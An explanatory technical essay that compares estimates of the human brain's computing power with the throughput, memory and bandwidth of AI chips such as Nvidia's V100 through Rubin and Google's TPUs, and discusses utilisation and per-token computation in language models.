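# Comparing estimates of the brain's computing power with AI chips and the cost of running language models

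## Brain estimates set against single GPUs and TPUs

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates the brain's computing power at 10^13 to 10^17 floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), based on counts of synapses (the connections between neurons) and of the nerve impulses, or spikes, that reach them. A floating point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Carlsmith compared the brain with Nvidia's V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A single V100 cost about $10,000 and offered about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is ten times the low end of the range, a tenth of the middle figure of 10^15 and a thousandth of the top. Fugaku cost about $1 billion and offered about 4×10^17 FLOP/s, which is 400 times the middle figure and four times the top.

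Carlsmith concluded that existing machines already covered the most plausible estimates. But Carlsmith also warned that the estimates assume memory and communication never slow the arithmetic, so they can't be used to tell which actual computer would match a brain. Dividing a chip's speed by a brain estimate therefore compares only arithmetic. The result is usually given in brain-equivalents, with one brain-equivalent most often set at 10^15 FLOP/s, the amount Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough. A rating of ten brain-equivalents doesn't mean that a chip can do the work of ten people.

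The figures for the two machines of 2020 are not quite comparable either, because they are for different levels of precision, the number of bits used for each number. Fugaku's figure comes from a benchmark that uses 64-bit numbers, as is usual in scientific simulation. The V100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the chip reaches less than a tenth of it at 64 bits. Precision has since become the main thing to check in any chip's specifications.

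### What a rating counts

Accelerators, the chips that companies build for neural networks, do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply matrices. Each step in such a unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which the industry counts as two FLOP. A chip's peak throughput is its speed when all these units are constantly in use. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give the figures needed to calculate it for Rubin, Nvidia's current data-centre GPU. Rubin has 224 processor blocks, each of which does 32,768 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick on 4-bit numbers, and its clock ticks 2.38 billion times a second. Multiplying these three numbers and doubling the result gives 3.5×10^16 FLOP/s, or 35 PFLOP/s. (One PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, or one brain-equivalent.) The same calculation gives 10 PFLOP/s for Blackwell, the previous generation, which has 160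 blocks, half as many steps per block and a clock of 1.90 billion ticks a second.

Chip ratings count each multiply-and-add as two FLOP, while Carlsmith's lowest budget allows one FLOP for each impulse that arrives at a synapse, which a chip would use a multiply-and-add to process. One could reasonably halve every chip's score to correct for this. The correction matters little, though, because the ends of the brain estimate's range differ by a factor of 10,000.

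The table gives peak throughput in PFLOP/s at three precisions: BF16 (16 bits per number), FP8 (8 bits), and FP4 (4 bits). TPUs are Google's accelerators, and the RTX 4090 is a graphics card for home computers.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.125 (FP16) | none | none | 16 or 32 | 0.9 |
| A100 | 0.31 | none | none | 80 | 2.0 |
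| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.35 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | about 180 | about 8 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | about 260 | about 8 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19 to 22 |
| TPU Ironwood | 2.3 | 4.6 | none | 192 | 7.4 |
| TPU 8t | not published | about 6.3 | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 |
| TPU 8i | not published | about 5 | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 |
| RTX 4090 | 0.17 | 0.33 to 0.66 | none | 24 | 1.0 |

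The Blackwell and Rubin rows use Nvidia's specifications for its eight-GPU HGX servers, with the totals for B200 and B300 divided by eight. The rows for the V100, A100, H100, Ironwood and RTX 4090 give the commonly quoted ratings, rounded. The RTX 4090 has two FP8 speeds because it computes faster when it keeps the running total at lower precision.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives only an FP4 peak for each of the two newest TPUs, the 8t and the 8i. It states that FP4 doubles the throughput of the 8t's matrix units, so the 8t's FP8 entry of 6.3 is half its FP4 peak of 12.6. The 8i's FP8 entry assumes the same ratio and is less certain.

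Rubin's bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. Nvidia lists it as 22 TB/s for the chip in its eight-GPU server, but 19.2 TB/s for the chip in its 72-GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Chu and colleagues reported in February 2026 that memory suppliers were struggling to reach the target, and they expected early shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s. The difference does not affect the chip's arithmetic ratings.

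In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that Rubin shipments were beginning. Nvidia said in its November results that racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. The British firm Nscale switched on its first Rubin servers the same month, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*. Nvidia's next major system, a larger rack called Kyber NVL144, was due in 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, mentions a rumour that it has been delayed to 2028 and notes that Nvidia's chief executive did not address the rumour.

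### Which column to use

Carlsmith's estimates are in FLOP but don't specify a precision, so comparing them with a chip requires choosing the precision at which to measure the chip's speed. The choice depends on how much detail one thinks a synapse's strength carries. If eight bits are enough, FP8 is the natural match, because the chip reads an 8-bit number for the connection, multiplies and adds.

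A chip's FP4 speed is a generous measure of its computing power, because four bits can distinguish only sixteen values. Language models can run at this precision because engineers fit a separate scale to each small group of numbers (groups of 16 in Nvidia's format) and then check that the model still performs well. We don't know whether software that did the brain's work could run at this precision too. It would also be inconsistent to allot eight bits to each synapse when estimating memory and then use four-bit figures when estimating speed.

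The BF16 column gives conservative figures, and the gap between it and the other columns is growing. Chu and colleagues put Rubin's throughput at about 3.5 times that of the rack version of Blackwell for FP4 and FP8, but only 1.6 times for 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix units only for the two shorter formats, which they think is because it expects most AI work to move to shorter numbers. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit throughput rose 32-fold, but a chart that compared the V100 at 16 bits with Rubin at 8 would show a 140-fold rise.

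### Dense and sparse ratings, and Nvidia's 50 PFLOP/s

Every throughput in the table is a dense rating, which assumes the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia also publishes sparse ratings, which are twice as high. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the total, so a chip could skip that step. Since the A100, Nvidia has included hardware that does this for a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four numbers are zero. The hardware skips the zeros and finishes in half the time, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations in the sparse rating.

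Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that customers ignored the sparsity feature because it meant deleting half of a model's weights and then retraining it. Brochures still listed the sparse ratings. Nvidia's HGX table gives 72 PFLOP/s of FP8 for eight B200 GPUs, or 9 per chip, but the dense figure, given only in a footnote, is half that. Using 9 instead of 4.5 doubles the number of brains each chip appears to match.

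For a while it was unclear whether Rubin's headline figure of 50 PFLOP/s at FP4 was a dense rating. An early article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis said it was. Nvidia's own introduction to the platform gave 50 for inference (running a finished model) and 35 for training, labelled "Transformer Engine compute" and "Dense compute" respectively. The labels suggest that the two ratings differ in kind, but Nvidia did not explain how. In February 2026 Chu and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, took 35 as the dense figure. They attributed the 50 to a compression engine that detects zeros already present in the data, so the gain would depend on how many zeros there were and the model's accuracy would not suffer. They added that many engineers doubted it would work well and that the number might be pure marketing.

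By July the mechanism looked less harmless. Ibarra and colleagues again describe a 2:4 pattern, but the chip now applies it to the intermediate values a model computes as it runs, not to its stored weights. The chip keeps two values in each group of four and sets the other two to zero, with no retraining needed. Nvidia's account of the Rubin architecture includes the same step in attention, the part of a language model that scores how much each earlier word matters to the next one. The discarded values may not have been zero already, and Ibarra and colleagues remarked that throwing out half the attention scores "is not obviously free". Nvidia had published no accuracy data at that point, but it showed some in August at the Hot Chips conference. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that sparse runs tracked dense ones across the benchmarks on the slide.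 Nvidia also said there that users switch the feature on with a flag.

The footnotes to Nvidia's rack specifications mark the 50 PFLOP/s figure as sparse and the 35 as dense, along with the 17.5 for FP8 and the 4 for BF16. The clock calculation supports this, since units that can complete 35 PFLOP/s reach 50 only by skipping some of the work. The labels "training" and "inference" are therefore misleading here. The "training" figure is still the better measure of how much arithmetic Rubin can do while running a model, unless the software is known to work after the pruning.

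### Eight bits, but which eight?

Nvidia's specifications give Rubin a surprisingly low rate for INT8, arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers. The HGX table lists 250 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 0.25 POPS (a POPS is 10^15 operations per second), while the FP8 rate on the same chip is 70 times as high. This is not a misprint, since the table's total for eight GPUs is 2 POPS and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists the same rate. The drop in INT8 rates began a generation earlier. The dense rate per GPU works out at 4.5 POPS for the B200 and about 0.19 for the B300, although the two chips have equal FP8 rates. The older A100, at about 0.62 POPS, is faster at INT8 than both the B300 and Rubin.

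Knowing that a format is 8-bit is not enough to determine a chip's speed. INT8 and FP8 have the same number of codes, but INT8 spaces its values evenly, while FP8 concentrates them near zero. Neural networks work well with the uneven spacing, and Nvidia appears to have devoted the chip area to the format its customers use. The choice of format greatly changes the comparison with the brain. A small whole-number addition is a reasonable way to picture an impulse reaching a synapse, but someone who therefore used the INT8 figure would conclude that Rubin equals a quarter of a brain, compared with 17.5 brains using the FP8 figure.

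The practical loss is smaller than 70-fold. BF16 represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, so a program that needs evenly spaced 8-bit values could run on the 16-bit units at 4 PFLOP/s, about a fourfold loss.

### The division

At FP8, one Rubin GPU has the computing power of 1,750 brains if a brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s, 17.5 if it needs 10^15, and 0.18 if it needs 10^17. The next table gives the corresponding figures for the chip's other kinds of arithmetic, including FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format.

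| Arithmetic on one Rubin GPU | Peak (10^15 per second) | Brains at 10^13 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| FP4, dense | 35 | 3,500 | 35 | 0.35 |
| FP8, dense | 17.5 | 1,750 | 17.5 | 0.18 |
| BF16, dense | 4 | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |
| INT8, dense | 0.25 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| FP32 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.13 | 0.0013 |

The answer depends far more on the brain estimate than on the number format. It changes by a factor of 10,000 across any row, but by a factor of only nearly 9 down the three dense floating point formats that AI software uses, from FP4 to BF16.

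Precision can still determine whether a chip matches a brain estimate, but only when the two figures are already close. At 10^13 FLOP/s, every accelerator in the first table passes at every precision it offers, including the V100 and the RTX 4090. At 10^17, no single chip passes, not even Rubin on its sparse rating. At 10^15, Rubin passes in all of its AI formats, while the H100 falls just short at 16 bits (0.99 times the estimate) and reaches about twice the estimate at 8 bits. The RTX 4090 falls short on all its dense ratings but passes on its sparse FP8 rating of about 1.3 PFLOP/s, so at this estimate the argument that one consumer card is enough for a brain depends on using the sparse rating.

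Six Rubin GPUs together exceed 10^17 FLOP/s at FP8, the top of the range, and a single eight-GPU server reaches 1.4×10^17. The 72-GPU rack reaches 1.26×10^18, which is 12.6 times the top figure, 1,260 times the middle one and 126,000 times the bottom one. The rack's FP8 figure is also about three times that of Fugaku, the 2020 supercomputer, but Fugaku's figure was measured at 64-bit precision. At that precision, the rack's standard rating is 2.4 PFLOP/s, less than a hundredth of Fugaku's.

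Low-precision chip ratings are also a poor match for the top of the brain range, 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith bases that figure partly on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a detailed description of how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes. The budget is about a million FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, with the equations stepped forward every tenth of a millisecond. Programs that solve such equations generally use 32 or 64 bits and do not consist mainly of matrix multiplications, so the FP8 and FP4 ratings do not apply to them. At Rubin's FP32 rate, 10^17 FLOP/s takes about 770 GPUs, or nearly eleven racks, compared with six GPUs at the FP8 rate. The FP8 figure could still apply if the equations don't need to be solved. Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and a trained network might spend the same 10^17 FLOP/s on low-precision matrix arithmetic.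 The result would then depend on software that performs as well as the detailed model without working like it.

Estimates can also exceed 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith budgets operations for each impulse that arrives at a synapse. Budgeting one operation per synapse every millisecond, whether or not an impulse arrives, would require at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. At FP8, 57 Rubin GPUs, most of a rack, provide 10^18. Carlsmith puts the chance that a brain needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Reaching 10^21 at FP8 takes about 57,000 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia's reference design for a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 of them and reaches 7×10^20. Google's newest network can join more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, for roughly 8.5×10^20 at FP8 and 1.7×10^21 at FP4. If only peak arithmetic counts, one very large installation could therefore roughly match even the 10^21 figure that Carlsmith considers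 improbably high.

One can also express the uncertainty about the brain's computing power in years of chip development. Throughput per chip rose 140-fold between the V100 in 2017 and Rubin in 2026, including the gain from moving from 16-bit to 8-bit precision. At that pace, throughput per chip would take about seventeen years to rise from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top. At the slower pace for 16-bit precision alone, it would take about twenty-four years.

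## Memory, bandwidth and idle synapses

A chip can do arithmetic only on numbers it can store and fetch in time. Carlsmith set both conditions aside to isolate the arithmetic, so the estimates alone don't show "which concrete computers can replicate human-level task performance". Carlsmith's impression was that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI or in brain modelling. On today's GPUs, a program that handled the brain's synapses one by one would run out of memory first, then memory bandwidth, both well before it ran out of FLOP/s.

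### Room for the synapses

Carlsmith's range assumes the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Storing the strength of each one in a single byte, the precision of an FP8 rating, would take 100 TB to 1 PB. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, so one brain's synapses would fill about 350 to 3,500 GPUs, or 5 to 48 racks. One Rubin has 17.5 times the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^15 FLOP/s. Even the 350 GPUs would have about 6,000 times that estimate, so nearly all of their computing power would be surplus.

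A synapse may need less than a byte of memory. Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) reconstructed a small block of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images and looked for pairs of synapses connecting the same nerve fibre to the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair had carried the same signals, so they should be the same size. Their sizes matched so closely that the team could distinguish about 26 sizes across the whole range, which takes 4.7 bits per synapse to store (the base-2 logarithm of 26). At that rate, the brain needs 59 to 590 TB, the memory of about 200 to 2,000 Rubin GPUs.

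This still leaves out the wiring. A program must also store which neuron each synapse leads to, and identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes. At one byte for the strength and five for the address, the synapses take up 600 TB to 6 PB, which would fill the memory of 2,100 to 21,000 GPUs. Connections between neighbouring neurons could use shorter addresses, so this estimate is high.

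Carlsmith cites Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have the 10,000 TB of memory that his brain simulation needed to store its synaptic weights (ten bytes per synapse, assuming 10^15 synapses). His program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. This uses more arithmetic to save memory, but it works only if a rule can produce the connections, and nobody has a rule that would regenerate what a particular brain has learned.

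All these calculations assume that the software must store something for every synapse. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the brain stores far less than its synapse count suggests. If he is right, the memory requirement could be much smaller.

### Operations per byte

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it fetches from memory. A chip's break-even intensity is its peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth. Below that value, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time because data doesn't arrive fast enough. For Rubin at FP8, the break-even intensity is 17.5×10^15 FLOP/s divided by 22×10^12 bytes per second, or about 800 FLOP per byte (about 900 at the 19.2 TB/s that Nvidia lists for the rack). For the V100 with 16-bit numbers, it was about 140 FLOP per byte. Chip designers have increased arithmetic throughput much faster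 than bandwidth, so it has become harder to keep a chip busy.

A spike through a synapse has an arithmetic intensity of about one FLOP per byte. The program fetches a one-byte strength and adds it to the receiving neuron's total, which is one FLOP by Carlsmith's count and two in a chip rating. Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s limits it to 2.2×10^13 spikes through synapses per second, which uses 0.25% of its peak computing throughput.

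Carlsmith's range comes from multiplying 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Fetching one byte per spike would require 10 to 1,000 TB per second, the bandwidth of half a Rubin GPU to 45 of them. At 10^15 spikes per second and one FLOP each, which gives the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the arithmetic would use 6 percent of one GPU, but the fetching would need 45. Even at 100 FLOP per spike, those 45 GPUs could do about eight times the arithmetic required.

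Bandwidth is less of an obstacle than capacity, because each GPU added for its memory also adds bandwidth. A Rubin GPU can read its entire 288 GB of memory in 13 milliseconds, or 76 times a second. If neurons fire once a second on average, the program needs to read each synapse only once a second. A machine with enough memory to hold the synapses can therefore also read them fast enough, provided it reads them in order.

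### Scattered reads

Spikes don't arrive in order, so simulating them can require reading from random memory addresses. Nvidia's GPUs fetch data from memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so reading one byte from a random address also fetches at least 31 unneeded bytes. If every synapse required its own fetch, Rubin's useful bandwidth would fall from 22 TB/s to 0.7 TB/s, and the range would require 15 to 1,450 GPUs.

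A sensible layout avoids much of this. The program can store all of a neuron's outgoing synapses side by side and fetch them in one long read when the neuron fires. The writes are still scattered, because the program must then add the results to the totals of thousands of neurons stored throughout memory and across hundreds of chips. If the designers spread 10^14 synapses over 350 GPUs at random, nearly every neuron would have targets on most of the chips, so each chip would have to receive nearly every spike in the brain. With 10^11 neurons firing once a second and five bytes to identify each, that is about 500 GB per second into every chip, over links that are much slower than the chip's own memory. Keeping neighbouring neurons on the same chip would reduce the traffic, since many of the brain's connections are short.

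The brain doesn't have this problem in the same form. Adam Marblestone, one of the scientists Carlsmith consulted, pointed out that the brain keeps long-term memory and computing in the same place, whereas an ordinary computer keeps them apart and has the overhead of moving data between them.

Supercomputer rankings show how large the loss can be. The TOP500 project ranks machines by how fast they solve dense systems of equations. It also publishes results for HPCG, a benchmark that uses sparse systems, where most coefficients are zero. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine in Shenzhen, the fastest machine in June 2026, reached 2.198×10^18 FLOP/s on the dense test but only 2.2×10^16 on HPCG, or 1 percent. El Capitan in California also drops to about 1 percent. Fugaku has about a quarter of El Capitan's dense speed but nearly matches it on HPCG, with 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s to El Capitan's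 1.74×10^16, as TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) shows. These results don't predict how brain software would perform, because both tests use 64-bit numbers and HPCG's equations come from a regular grid, which is tidier than a brain's wiring.

### What silent synapses cost

The estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s counts operations only at synapses that a spike reaches. Most synapses are silent at any given moment, and a silent synapse adds nothing to the receiving neuron's total input. The matrix units that produce Rubin's 17.5 PFLOP/s multiply whole blocks of numbers, including zeros, so a silent synapse takes as long to process as an active one.

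The penalty depends on the firing rate and the time step. If the program advances in steps of one millisecond and the average neuron fires once a second, only one synapse in 1,000 is active in any step, and a dense program does 1,000 times as many multiplications as the estimate includes. At one spike every ten seconds, it does 10,000 times as many. According to Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, more than 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain consumes, which puts the penalty at 320 or more for one-millisecond steps. Sandberg also concludes that the brain doesn't have enough energy to fire more than 1 percent of its neurons at once. That makes the penalty at least 100 for any step short enough to capture a single moment of activity.

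The extra arithmetic of multiplying every synapse once per millisecond, at two FLOP each, takes about 11 to 114 Rubins, fewer than the 350 to 3,500 needed to store the synapses. The extra memory traffic requires many more. Reading every synapse a thousand times a second takes 10^17 to 10^18 bytes per second, or 4,500 to 45,000 Rubins. Steps of 13 milliseconds would reduce this to the number already needed for storage, but would make the timing of each spike less precise.

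Even these figures hold only if real connections can be packed into full blocks. A plain matrix with a row and a column for each of 10^11 neurons would have 10^22 entries, at least ten million for every actual synapse. The sparsity hardware on Nvidia chips doesn't help much either, since it skips at most half of the numbers and the program would need to skip 99.9 percent.

The alternative is event-driven software, which processes a synapse only when a spike reaches it. This avoids work on silent synapses but requires scattered memory access. On the figures here, it is still more efficient, because fetching 32 bytes to use one wastes less than multiplying hundreds or thousands of zeros.

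The table shows how many Rubin GPUs it would take to meet each requirement by itself. The low end assumes 10^14 synapses and the high end 10^15. For requirements that depend on spike rate, the low end assumes one spike every ten seconds, with 1 FLOP per synapse for each spike, and the high end assumes one spike per second, with 100 FLOP.

| Requirement | GPUs, low end | GPUs, high end |
|---|---|---|
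| Arithmetic at FP8, active synapses only | 0.0006 | 6 |
| Bandwidth, active synapses read in order | 0.5 | 45 |
| Bandwidth, a 32-byte fetch per active synapse | 15 | 1,450 |
| Memory, 4.7 bits per synapse | 200 | 2,000 |
| Memory, one byte per synapse | 350 | 3,500 |
| Memory, one byte plus a five-byte address | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| Bandwidth, every synapse read each millisecond | 4,500 | 45,000 |

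### Why language models serve many users at once

Language models have the same problem. To produce one token, a word or piece of a word, the chip must read every active parameter, meaning every learned number the model uses for that token, and it does only one multiply-and-add with each. With 8-bit parameters, that is two FLOP per byte, hardly more than for a spike through a synapse. The model must finish one token before starting the next, so for a single user the chip rereads the active parameters for every token.

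Operators get around this by processing many users' conversations together in a batch, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates that the H100's arithmetic units are fully occupied at FP8 only when about 295 tokens share each fetch. The same calculation for Rubin gives about 400.

The post's main example is a Llama 3 model with 69 billion parameters, running at 8 bits on two H100s for 64 users. Each step moves 69 GB of parameters and 16 GB of stored results from the users' earlier tokens (the KV cache). This takes 12.75 milliseconds, so the chips produce about 5,000 tokens per second. A single user on the same two chips would get a token every 10.4 milliseconds, or 96 per second. So 64 users get 52 times as much output from the same hardware, and each waits only about a quarter longer per token. The chips' utilisation, the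 share of peak throughput they achieve, rises from 0.3 percent to 18 percent, a gain that someone running a large model alone at home does not get.

Prompts are easier to process efficiently because all their tokens are available from the start and the chip can handle them together. Serving software can use the chip's idle time during other users' replies to process pieces of new prompts. If every user in the example sends a prompt as long as the reply, this raises the theoretical utilisation to about 35 percent.

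Batching has a limit because users share the parameters but not the KV cache. If conversations are ten times as long, each user's cache grows to 2.5 GB, the two H100s have room for only about 36 users, and utilisation while generating drops to between 5 and 7 percent. Google designed its two newest TPUs around the different demands of running and training models, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The 8i, meant for running models, is the larger chip and has eight stacks of memory. The 8t, meant for training, has six stacks but a higher peak throughput. To reach peak throughput at FP4, the 8i must perform about 1,170 FLOP for each byte it reads from memory, and the 8t about 1,940.

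A dense program simulating a brain with 10^14 synapses needs the memory bandwidth of 4,500 Rubin GPUs but leaves nearly all of their arithmetic capacity unused. With batching, the same GPUs could run about 400 copies of the brain in step, or about 11 GPUs per copy, if the copies had identical synapses and there was enough memory for each copy's current state. Copies that kept learning separately would soon have different synapses, and each would then need its own memory and bandwidth. Language models avoid this because all their users normally share one fixed set of parameters.

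### How much of the peak real systems reach

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, assumes that language models in service achieve 5 to 30 percent of their chips' peak throughput. The range rests partly on estimates for two openly available models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. *How fast can an LLM go?* compared its theoretical limits with results from InferenceMAX, a public benchmark, and found that most configurations reached 20 to 50 percent of the possible performance. Applying those percentages to the 35 percent ceiling in the H100 example gives about 7 to 18 percent of peak, which is within Epoch AI's range.

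Training achieves higher utilisation because all the data is available in advance and the batches can be huge. Uptime Institute's *UII Update 362* (2025) puts well-optimised training at 35 to 45 percent of what the chips can deliver, and expects lower utilisation for inference because users' requests vary in number and complexity. Operators also deliberately give up some utilisation to reply faster. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a GPU produces the most tokens when it serves many clients at once, but a company that promises each customer a fast reply has to use smaller batches.

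A much-repeated figure of 5 percent utilization comes from the software company Cast AI, which looked for computing capacity that customers rent and leave idle. It examined tens of thousands of computing clusters on the three largest cloud services, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*. A GPU can be fully occupied by this measure while most of its arithmetic units wait for data from memory, so the figure does not confirm the bottom of Epoch's range.

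At 5 to 30 percent utilisation, Rubin's 17.5 brain-equivalents at FP8 fall to between 0.9 and 5.3, and the H100's two fall to between 0.1 and 0.6. Only the chip figures need this adjustment, because the brain estimate already counts work done rather than a theoretical peak. But this utilisation range is for language models, which engineers have spent years fitting to these chips, and an event-driven brain program might achieve far less. At the quarter of one percent calculated above for spikes through synapses, Rubin would provide about 0.04 brain-equivalents.

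Epoch has since introduced an index of how well chips run models, which covers memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Tracking FLOP/s alone would have understated the growth by a factor of 1.8. Accounting for memory therefore doesn't always make the machines look worse, because FLOP/s understates progress when chipmakers improve memory and networking faster than arithmetic.

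### Traversed edges per second

One can also compare brains with computers by how fast they move signals, leaving out arithmetic. *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, proposes doing this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the score in a supercomputer benchmark called Graph500. The computer receives a huge random network of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Starting from one vertex, it must find every other vertex it can reach by following the edges. This takes almost no arithmetic, so the score depends on memory access and on the links between processors.

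To estimate the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS), AI Impacts treated neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, and counted each spike through a synapse as one traversal. It multiplied 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. The highest-scoring computer in November 2014, Sequoia, reached 2.3×10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range. At the prices of the time, matching the brain's TEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

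AI Impacts argued that the brain's communication is easier to estimate than its computation, because spikes carry most long-distance signals and we know roughly how many there are. Using TEPS also avoids having to guess how many FLOP each spike is worth, which accounts for a factor of 100 in Carlsmith's range. But the TEPS and FLOP estimates are not wholly separate, because both multiply synapses by firing rates, and an error in either number would affect both.

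The comparison also assumes that following an edge is about as demanding as delivering a spike. One AI Impacts author expected the resulting error to be less than a factor of two. The benchmark's networks had up to 2×10^12 vertices with about 32 edges each, while the brain has 10^11 neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 connections each, counting both incoming and outgoing ones. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little. It thought the benchmark's random networks were, if anything, the harder case, since more of the brain's connections are local.

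Machines have since moved well into the brain's range. In June 2025 Fugaku led the Graph500 list with 2.04×10^14 TEPS on 152,064 nodes, according to Fujitsu (2025). On the next list, a cluster of 8,192 H100 GPUs at the cloud company CoreWeave took the lead with 4.1×10^14 TEPS, according to Nvidia. Nvidia's engineers had to write new software that let the GPUs send each other large numbers of small messages without going through the CPUs. Until then, the largest problems of this kind had mostly run on machines without GPUs.

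The CoreWeave result is equivalent to 5×10^10 TEPS per H100, so matching the brain's estimated TEPS would take about 360 to 12,800 H100s. At an assumed rent of $2 to $3 an hour per chip, they would cost between $700 and $38,000 an hour, well above the $100 an hour that AI Impacts expected by 2029. Measured by FP8 arithmetic, half an H100 is enough to match the middle estimate for the brain.

The same result gives a rough measure of how much scattered access slows the chip. With 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, an H100 could read 3.35×10^12 one-byte synapses per second in order, which is 67 times the number of edges it traversed per second. Part of the gap comes from the edges' addresses, which take up more than a byte, and part from the network between the chips. If Rubin's score rose in proportion to its bandwidth, matching the AI Impacts range would take about 55 to 1,950 Rubins.

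Even this comparison may overstate the GPUs' performance. The Graph500 score divides the number of edges in the network by the time taken, and fast programs skip many edges that lead to vertices they have already found. A program simulating the brain can't skip a spike just because an earlier one reached the same neuron. TEPS also doesn't measure memory capacity. The network in the CoreWeave run had 35 trillion edges, between a ninth and a fifth of AI Impacts' estimate of the number of synapses in the brain. At the same number of edges per chip, storing all the synapses would take 42,000 to 75,000 H100s.

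## Computation per token in language models

A language model uses about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, so its computation per token, in FLOP, is about twice its number of active parameters. This figure is needed to compare a running model, and not just a chip, with the brain estimates.

### Where the two FLOP come from

Nearly all of a model's parameters are entries in matrices. A token enters each layer as a list of numbers, and the layer multiplies that list by its matrices. Each matrix entry is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP. Passing one token through all the layers (a forward pass) therefore takes 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters. For the Llama 3 model in *How fast can an LLM go?*, which has 69.3 billion parameters, that is 1.39×10^11 FLOP.

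The rule leaves out some small operations, such as rescaling the list between layers. It also doesn't apply to the input embedding, a table that gives each possible token its starting list of numbers, because the model looks up one row of this table without multiplying anything. Whether to count the embedding as active is a matter of convention, and the choice noticeably changes the total for small models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 3.31 billion active parameters without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it, a gap of 13 percent. Computation per token is estimated by doubling the 3.31 billion figure.

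### The attention term

Attention adds computation that depends on the length of the text rather than the number of parameters. For each new token, every attention layer compares the token with all earlier ones, then takes a weighted average of the information stored about them. Each step takes two FLOP per stored number, so the total is 4 × T × D FLOP per layer, where T is the number of earlier tokens and D is the number of stored numbers each step uses per earlier token.

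The Llama 3 model has 80 layers and a D of 8,192, so each earlier token adds 2.6 million FLOP to the computation for the next one. After 1,000 tokens, this adds about 2 percent to the computation for the parameters. The two amounts are equal at about 53,000 tokens. At a million tokens, far more than this model can process, each new token would take 20 times the computation given by the 2-FLOP rule.

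Developers have worked to shrink this term. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on two open-weight models, describes attention as the main computational bottleneck in very long texts. Its models merge the stored results of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, and some layers then use only some of those entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27 percent as many FLOP per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. Another approach is to replace most attention layers with a kind whose computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does this in 69 of its 93 layers.

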